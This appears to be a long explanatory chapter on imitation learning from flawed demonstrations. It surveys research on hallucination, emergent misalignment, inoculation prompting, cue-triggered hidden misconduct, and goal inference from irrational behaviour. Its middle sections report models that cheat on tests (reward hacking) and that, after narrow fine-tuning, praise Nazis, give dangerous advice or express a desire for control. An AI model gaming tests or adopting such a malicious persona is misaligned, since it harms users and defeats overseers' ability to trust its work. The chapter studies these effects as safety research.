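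Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this account with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). (To hallucinate is to produce plausible falsehoods.) They predicted that on an unfamiliar question, a model falls back on the kind of answer that its unfamiliar training examples had. In one multiple-choice experiment, the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

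They then trained three models on trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that answer instead. They trained the third model on as many "I don't know" answers as the second but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Admissions of ignorance therefore help only if they match what the *model* doesn't know. A writer's honest admissions usually won't, because the writer has different gaps in knowledge.

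Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer or decline based on its own knowledge instead of its teacher's. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for "I don't know", the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When they deducted nothing for it, the model declined to answer them. Under the second rule, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, and this chance depends on what the model knows.

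### Training on facts a model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured a related side effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They gave PaLM 2-S, a Google model, 170 attempts at each of many factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on true answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

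The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at other questions. The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. When the researchers stopped training early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. When they continued until it had learned every training answer, this fell to 55.8%. Long training on known facts alone did little harm.

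Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" prevented most of the errors. These are the results for training sets in which half the facts were unknown, as percentages of all test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers, full length | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
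| "I don't know" for unknown facts, full length | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

But the model also declines some questions it could have answered. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented the damage from long training, without lowering accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. This fits the finding that the harm spread from questions about where a place is to unrelated ones, such as who founded a company. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, which could produce the same errors without a general habit of guessing. The 2024 experiments also used only one model and short answers.

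Models also make things up for reasons other than learning from better-informed writers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none, and that this applies to models with search tools too. *Innovation* (2026) develops a framework with a narrow idea of truth, in which a fact is any statement that could appear in the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

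### Right actions that make bad lessons

Calling these demonstrations imperfect may seem odd, because the staff who threw away cracked cups and the writer who looked up a birthday did exactly what the designers wanted. More skilful or honest demonstrators wouldn't help, and better-informed ones could make the problem worse by giving firm answers to more questions that the model can't answer.

But a demonstration also has to teach, and how well it teaches depends on the learner. A true answer to an obscure question may be a good example for a model that knows the fact and a bad one for a model that doesn't. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, "I don't know" was the better training example, even though it is a poor reply from someone who has the answer in front of them. A correct answer can therefore reasonably be called faulty as instruction for a particular learner, even when it has no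 fault as a reply. A reviewer who checks only whether each answer is correct will approve all such demonstrations.

### What the repairs assume

The most direct fix is to give the learner the missing information, for example by adding a sensor that detects cracks. For a chatbot with a search tool, the demonstration could include the writer's search as well as the answer. This works only if the designers know what is missing.

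In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading inputs by varying how a task starts, which designers can usually control. Their method then hides those inputs, without needing a reward or any questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influenced the expert. But it only handles misleading inputs that the learner can observe and that are already separated into distinct variables. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

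*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) builds on a method from economics to handle causes that the learner can't observe. Airline ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a system that doesn't know the date may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The system can avoid this mistake by using fuel costs as an *instrumental variable*. Fuel costs change ticket prices but affect demand only through those prices, so the system can learn the real effect of price from how sales change when fuel costs change. The method fails if the instrumental variable affects the outcome in any other way, and Shao acknowledges that real data may not satisfy such strong assumptions.

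Shao's version for imitation learning assumes that the expert can observe some of the hidden causes and that earlier events contain information about them. The policy therefore uses the history of the task, and the method is designed to filter out misleading patterns caused by noise. Using history is risky, since a policy can learn from it to copy its own past actions. The method also wouldn't help the kitchen robot, because whether one cup has a crack is unrelated to the cups before it.

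## A model trained on insecure code that misbehaves elsewhere

Recordings also leave out the demonstrators' reasons for acting, and a model's later behaviour can depend on which reasons the recordings suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned chatbots on examples of insecure code. Some of the chatbots then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers used the term *emergent misalignment* for this pattern, in which training on one narrow flaw leads to misbehaviour on many unrelated topics.

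The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). For example, a user might ask for a login page and get a working one that anyone can break into. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the resulting misbehavior outside coding was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

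The main test was a set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, what to do when bored, and which historical figures to invite to dinner. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fit human values and on how coherent it was. Most later studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence, a cutoff that excludes gibberish.

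After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task. The misaligned models also did worse on TruthfulQA.

### The same code for a different reason

Betley and co-authors had two controls:

| User's request | Answer in the demonstration | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
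| The same coding task | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The second row shows that fine-tuning on code doesn't cause the effect by itself. The third row is more informative because its answers are the same as in the first, so training raises the probability of the same flawed code in both cases. Only the request differs. Betley and co-authors suggested that the teaching request explains the insecure code without any bad intentions, while the ordinary request doesn't.

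The earlier calculation about careful and careless programmers can be adapted to show how this might work. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the assistant in the examples is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 10% of the time. But if the user asks for insecure code to show a class, both write it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the assistant is malicious:

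| Insecure answers so far | After ordinary requests | After teaching requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.1% |

Malice is a better explanation than carelessness for 6,000 flawed answers out of 6,000. A careless assistant would also write insecure code, but it would have no reason to praise Nazis. If a careless assistant writes insecure code 60% of the time and a malicious one does so 90% of the time, each flawed answer favours malice by a factor of 1.5, and 20 flawed answers favour it by a factor of more than 3,000. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but it may have a similar result.

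A prompting experiment supports the same conclusion. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers in a model's prompt either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents. The demonstrations led to broadly misaligned answers 27.5% of the time when they contained financial advice and 26.3% when they contained sports advice, while the documents led to none.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions were presented as preparation for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. For GPT-4o, the rate with the class framing was only 0.3%. A stated teaching purpose may therefore sometimes limit the misconduct to prompts about teaching instead of preventing it.

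### Harmless cheating and bad advice

*Reward hacking* is another name for specification gaming. For example, a program can pass a test by storing the expected answer instead of calculating it. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and co-authors collected demonstrations of such cheating on harmless tasks and found that models trained on them also misbehaved in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Training on very similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect.

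Other models can learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of 605 of these demonstrations and harmless examples. Its cheating score on new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100, but at most 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.45% before training. When Epifano trained an instruction-following version of the same model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, 28.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

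Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on bad advice also produced the effect. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money quickly.

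It is less clear whether ordinary human mistakes would also cause broad misalignment, since most of these flawed answers were deliberate errors generated by language models. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless text written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

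### A "toxic persona" inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to something people can recognise. The search had four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity as it processes ordinary text. This produced 2.1 million features.
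2. Run the test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Artificially strengthen or weaken each feature while the model answers, and see whether its behaviour changes. Keep the ten that affect misalignment most.
4. Find the texts that activate those ten.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

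This misbehavior fits the idea that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. The flawed demonstrations are more likely to come from a character who gives bad answers, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

The experiment is good evidence that these features can cause misalignment, because the researchers changed them directly. Different training sets activated different features and produced different kinds of misconduct, so no single "evil" feature seems to explain every case. For instance, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

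The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

### Asking for the flaw during training

If an innocent reason for a flaw reduces the harm, developers can add one themselves. Two teams published this method, *inoculation prompting*, in October 2025. It works as follows:

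1. Take the demonstrations, including the flawed ones.
2. Write an instruction that asks for the flaw or accounts for it. For code that cheats on tests, it might ask for a program that passes the given test and fails on other inputs.
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, but leave the answers unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

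Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the flaw less surprising. Under the log-probability objective, less surprising answers produce smaller updates. In a simple policy that scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities, each training step raises the recorded answer's score in proportion to 1 − π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the answer's current probability. If a flawed answer starts with a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 80%, the factor is 0.2, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

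They demonstrated the method with mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers and then tested them on other questions in English, without the training instruction:

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
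| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copies mostly learned the habit that the instruction didn't mention. The separation was less clear with a slightly different test prompt, which lowered the 75% figure to 35%.

Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." against emergent misalignment. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code or reward hacks, but the models kept the narrow flaw of writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention a flaw had no such benefit, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters.

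In the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programs that cheated on their tests. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It could still learn the language and format of the code from the cheating examples.

Wichers and colleagues recommend testing instructions on the original model and choosing the one that best produces the flaw. In four of five comparisons, how well an instruction produced the flaw correlated with its protective effect, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth comparison used a model that had never learned to follow instructions, so none of the instructions produced the flaw.

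Small changes in wording can weaken the method. In a test on excessive agreement with users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its Claude models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and co-authors reported that it cut emergent misalignment in that setting by 75–90%. But a later replication by Golechha and co-authors found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the training.

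### Misconduct that returns with a cue

In 2026 Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent cures leave misconduct that comes back when a prompt resembles the training data. These are their results for GPT-4o:

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Write the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
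| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | The same | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Say the user is bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The misconduct is still broad when the cue is present, so a coding prompt can bring out extreme opinions as well as insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the bad examples teach both a general tendency and a context-specific one. Training on ordinary chat removes most of the general tendency, but ordinary chat contains few situations that would correct the context-specific one.

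Training on ten thousand good examples after the bad ones left very little misconduct, even with the cue, while mixing good and bad examples left a lot of misconduct hidden.

An instruction used for inoculation can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking facts that fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as a love of Wagner, mixed with ordinary examples. The answers about Hitler all shared an unusual format. When a question asked for this format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Including an instruction in training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten models. But when the researchers put the instruction back during testing, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character often made the models identify as Hitler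 again.

Developers might avoid repeating the instruction, but innocent prompts can have the same effect. Inoculated models trained on insecure code became misaligned when told they were a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could cause misalignment. Developers would be unlikely to think of testing such prompts.

Some changes to training reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers. When they tested the model with that instruction, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test of a different model, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning.

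Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, add another round of training. They collect the model's normal answers without the inoculation instruction, then train it to give the same answers with the instruction present. This reduced misalignment under the original instruction to nearly zero on three open models, and also reduced it under paraphrases. Developers have to know the cue to train against it, which is easy for an instruction they wrote but harder for an accidental cue such as fish.

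### Giving the explanation in advance

Adding an instruction to every training prompt works only for training that the developer controls. Researchers have therefore tried teaching models the explanation earlier, so that it might protect them during later training.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on synthetic documents about a quarantine setting, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the invented word in the prompts, and tested it without the word.

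On new questions asking for the same kinds of advice, the model's misalignment rate was 0.21, against 0.49 for a comparison model that was not given the documents. Across six broader tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The model also kept harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German.

But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and did about as well on the broader tests. The earlier training worked on a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably on smaller and larger models from the same family. Prompts similar to the fine-tuning prompts also brought back some misconduct, even without the invented word.

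Jose and Stastny (2026) report a clearer failure in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then defended this view when asked about it, even in debates and under hostile questioning.

Next, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could earn the reward by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without the documents had combined misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while those also trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. When they added an inoculation instruction to the set-up without the documents, scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

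Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did produce those views in the model after it learned to cheat. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's statements about cheating to predict how learning to cheat will change it.

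### Correct the bad examples or delete them

Epifano tested whether correcting bad demonstrations works better than deleting them. The original training set mixed 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with an equal number of ordinary chats. In one version, a language model rewrote some of the bad answers to be accurate and safe, while another version left out the same examples. When the training set was unchanged, 28.5% of answers to general questions were misaligned.

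| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction | Medical examples still bad after deletion | Medical examples still bad after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 100% | 50% |

The last two columns suggest why deletion has so little effect. Even after half the bad answers are deleted, every remaining medical example is bad, so a policy that copies the examples still gives bad medical advice every time. Correction adds good medical answers for the model to copy.

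Each figure averages only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance. But correction also worked better than deletion with a different model and with bad financial advice. For reward hacks, correcting a quarter of the demonstrations lowered the cheating score by 21 points, while deleting them changed almost nothing.

Adding correct answers can reduce misalignment even when they don't correct specific mistakes in the data. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad advice with an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%. Rewording bad answers without correcting their content did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having correct answers in the data, although correcting the original mistakes may reduce misalignment further.

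In practice, somebody still has to recognise the mistakes and know the right answers. Epifano tried to find the bad examples by estimating each training example's influence on the model, but this failed. A language model that judged the examples' content did better. Epifano didn't test whether cues could bring the misconduct back after correction.

### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question the evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice caused emergent misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and more bad advice didn't bring it back.

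However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after the good advice, and they conclude that much of the apparent cure came from the difference in length. They also did not find a sudden internal change that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. But they looked at how the trained parameters moved, not at the persona features that Wang and colleagues found.

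This matters for claims that the problem is easy to fix, such as Wang and colleagues' report that 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment in GPT-4o. It has less bearing on whether emergent misalignment exists, since Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves and say only that it may be less robust than earlier work implied.

The closest thing to a reply is another experiment by Epifano, who cites their finding. Epifano took models that gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time and trained them briefly on 1,712 further examples. The rate fell to 2.4% when the examples were corrected medical advice, but only to 14.9% when they were ordinary chats with answers of similar length. Answer length therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but Epifano didn't test whether training on more bad advice would reverse it.

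Another objection is that harmless data can produce similar results. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, which it compares with 4.0% in an earlier study of flawed code. If training on odd tastes has as much effect as training on bad conduct, a few per cent of misaligned answers is weak evidence that a model has learned to be malicious.

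The measurements also vary between studies. Tan and colleagues counted answers scoring below 50 for human values as misaligned, while many others used a cutoff of 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that researchers who rely on a single rate can mistake a loss of ability for bad behaviour, and that models with similar rates can behave very differently. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately and comparing each with the original model's.

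The evidence that narrow training can cause broad misconduct is strong, and several teams have reproduced the effect in models from different developers. The size of the effect is much less certain. The rate of misconduct measured in one model with one set of questions poorly predicts the rate for other models or questions.

### Bad conduct or one narrow flaw?

On one reading, the failure is misspecification, because the demonstrations showed an assistant secretly harming its users, which nobody wanted, and the model learned to be that kind of assistant. On the other, it is misgeneralisation, because the demonstrations showed one flaw in one kind of code, and the model extended it to other conversations even though nothing in the data supported doing so.

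The teaching control favours the first reading, because the request should have made little difference if the model were only extending a habit of writing flawed code. Inoculation prompting also supports this reading, since it works when the instruction accounts for the flaw. The toxic persona feature supports it as well, because it suggests that training strengthened a bad character.

The harmless preferences support the second reading, because a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos isn't bad conduct. Tan and colleagues partly defend the first. They found that the "malicious, evil" instruction also protected models trained on unpopular tastes, and suggest that the models associate such tastes with malice. But that association would come from the models' earlier training, not from anything bad in the demonstrations.

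Work by Soligo and co-authors (2026) also supports the second reading. As Epifano summarises it, a model can learn only the narrow flaw, but only if training penalises changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without this penalty, the model learns the broad solution, which is more stable and efficient. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise cites the work as showing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind.

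The readings seem to explain different parts of the failure. The insecure code is a demonstrator gap, since even a perfect copy of the demonstrators would write it. The hostility is mostly a learning gap. The demonstrations contain no replies to someone who is bored, so a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise friendly would also fit them. What the demonstrations imply about their author helps explain why the model becomes hostile rather than, say, forgetful.

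A developer checking training data therefore needs to read each answer together with its request. The harmful set and the teaching set contain identical code, so a developer who looks only for flawed answers can't tell them apart.

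## Working out what a fallible person wanted from what they did

A learner that only copies people never has to represent why they acted. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reason by looking for a reward that would explain a record of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward to a policy that earns it, and is then used to train a policy on the inferred reward.

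A system that knows the goal doesn't have to repeat its teachers' mistakes. If a robot works out that the kitchen staff want dry cups, it can put every cup upside down, even though the staff leave one in ten upright by mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds that a reward can carry over to new environments and is usually a shorter description of a task than a full list of what to do. T-REX is a related method that uses rankings as well as demonstrations.

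If the designers only want a good imitation, the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it produces useful behaviour. The reward has to be right if the system will pursue the goal in ways nobody demonstrated.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even flawless demonstrations don't uniquely determine the demonstrator's goal. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good, so it fits any recording. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which policy is best.

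A less obvious ambiguity involves payments that cancel out. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), and add this to the reward for every step:

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

Here γ is the *discount rate*, the factor that reduces a reward's value for each step of delay. When the system leaves a situation, it loses whatever it gained by entering, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by such offsetting gains and losses, by a positive multiplier, or by changes that average out over an action's random outcomes.

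These differences are harmless while the environment stays the same, but they can matter when it changes. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity. Since people make mistakes, the learner also needs a model of how they choose.

### Doughnuts and fruit

The usual model assumes *noisy choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

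P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and then act as well as possible. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. β is much like 1/τ, where τ is a language model's sampling temperature.

Suppose an office worker can have a doughnut or a piece of fruit every afternoon and takes the doughnut 70% of the time. With β = 1, the model implies that the doughnut is worth ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more than the fruit. But perhaps this person really prefers the fruit by 0.5, and the sight of the doughnut adds a temptation of 1.35. The net pull towards the doughnut is still 0.85, so this explanation predicts the same choices.

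A system that accepts the first reading will serve a doughnut every day. If the second reading is true, the worker was already losing an average of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 a day, and the system raises that loss to 0.5. The demonstrator gap is 0.35, and the objective gap is the additional 0.15.

A different β doesn't help, because the inferred difference is 0.42 with β = 2 and 1.69 with β = 0.5, and both favour the doughnut. Watching more afternoons would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise.

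### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour. They generously assume that it knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Three readings still always fit:

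| Reading | What the person wants | How the person chooses | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Whatever they do | Takes the best action | Doing the same |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Anything except what they do | Takes the worst action | Doing something else |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

On the second reading, a driver who brakes for pedestrians wants to hit them and is hopeless at it.

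*Any* reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Without further assumptions, a system that tries to help can therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its loss under some possible goal would be at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and goal.

The natural reply is that the three readings are contrived and that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. They then argue as follows:

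1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and this takes hardly any extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into any of the three readings. For the rational one, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
3. The three readings are therefore among the shortest explanations that fit.
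4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. So a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Step 4 involves the same symmetry that let LEOS-IL swap its skilled and unskilled demonstrators.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human choice has to contain many facts like this. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity still doesn't distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite.

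A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the right explanation could be a single character. But whoever designed that language would already have to know that explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the problem either.

Paul Christiano calls one version of this task the "easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, leaving only the difficulty of finding a policy better than the one the system is learning from. Christiano thinks this difficulty deserves more theoretical research. Predicting the office worker perfectly is enough to copy the 70%, but improving on it requires knowing which choices were mistakes.

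### Assumptions and other evidence

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that nobody could learn from observation alone. The result therefore leaves goal inference possible, but designers have to supply such assumptions, such as that a sudden craving at the moment of choice doesn't count as a preference.

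Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is acting very confidently. She stays in, which may be because she wants to win and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes from his manner that he has the better cards. If her decision process calculated the odds from the cards, she wants to win, and if it read Bob's behaviour, she wants to flatter him. But an observer has to know what each part of the process represents, which is difficult to work out in a human brain.

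Another option is to ask people what they value, though their answers can change with the order of the questions. Steinhardt and Evans discuss, in a post in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. For example, the office worker could choose each afternoon's snack that morning, when there are no doughnuts in sight. This assumes that the morning choice is a better guide to what the worker wants. Steinhardt and Evans also note that turning the idea into a safe and practical algorithm remains hard.

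A learner can also try to learn a person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 method that starts with a flexible planner set to make noisily rational choices, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The method relies either on people being close to noisily rational or on training the planner with supervised examples, in which the person's goal is known. For instance, if people told to pick the least sugary snack still pick doughnuts, their choices are evidence about temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the method a promising first try, but it still assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when researchers don't know their goals.

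### When the model of the person is wrong

Temptation is only one thing a model can leave out. Steinhardt and Evans describe three other kinds of error:

- **Actions.** A model may think a person could have done something that they couldn't, and conclude that they preferred not to. It may also treat a reflex as a choice, such as a pilot hitting back at an attacker.
- **Information.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk.
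- **Plans.** Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the plan may do worse.

The 99-day example shows why we shouldn't choose between models by predictive accuracy alone. The wrong model also fails when circumstances change, because it predicts that the person will ignore a shortcut.

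Steinhardt and Evans used a simulated procrastinator to test how much it matters when a model leaves out a bias. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and waits until the last. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the task at once or never, because finishing early is slightly better. After six days of waiting, this model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise.

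A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives extra weight to immediate effort and rewards. Suppose Alice counts today's effort in full and later effort at half. Each day, working now seems twice as hard as working tomorrow, so she keeps waiting until the deadline. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. Adding the right bias helped a great deal, but the researchers already knew which bias to add.

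Some mistakes about what a person values can survive any amount of testing against their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a huge range of circumstances. Someone who knows about addiction may still doubt that theory, and wouldn't want an AI assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments.

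### Which modelling errors do no harm

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

The model that assumes perfectly rational behaviour allows for no errors, while the noisy-choice model allows for many. The reward inferred under noisy choice has the same best policies as the true reward whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their errors otherwise. Like copying the majority, the method works only if the most common action is right, so it fails for the tempted office worker, who chooses the doughnut more often even though it is the worse option.

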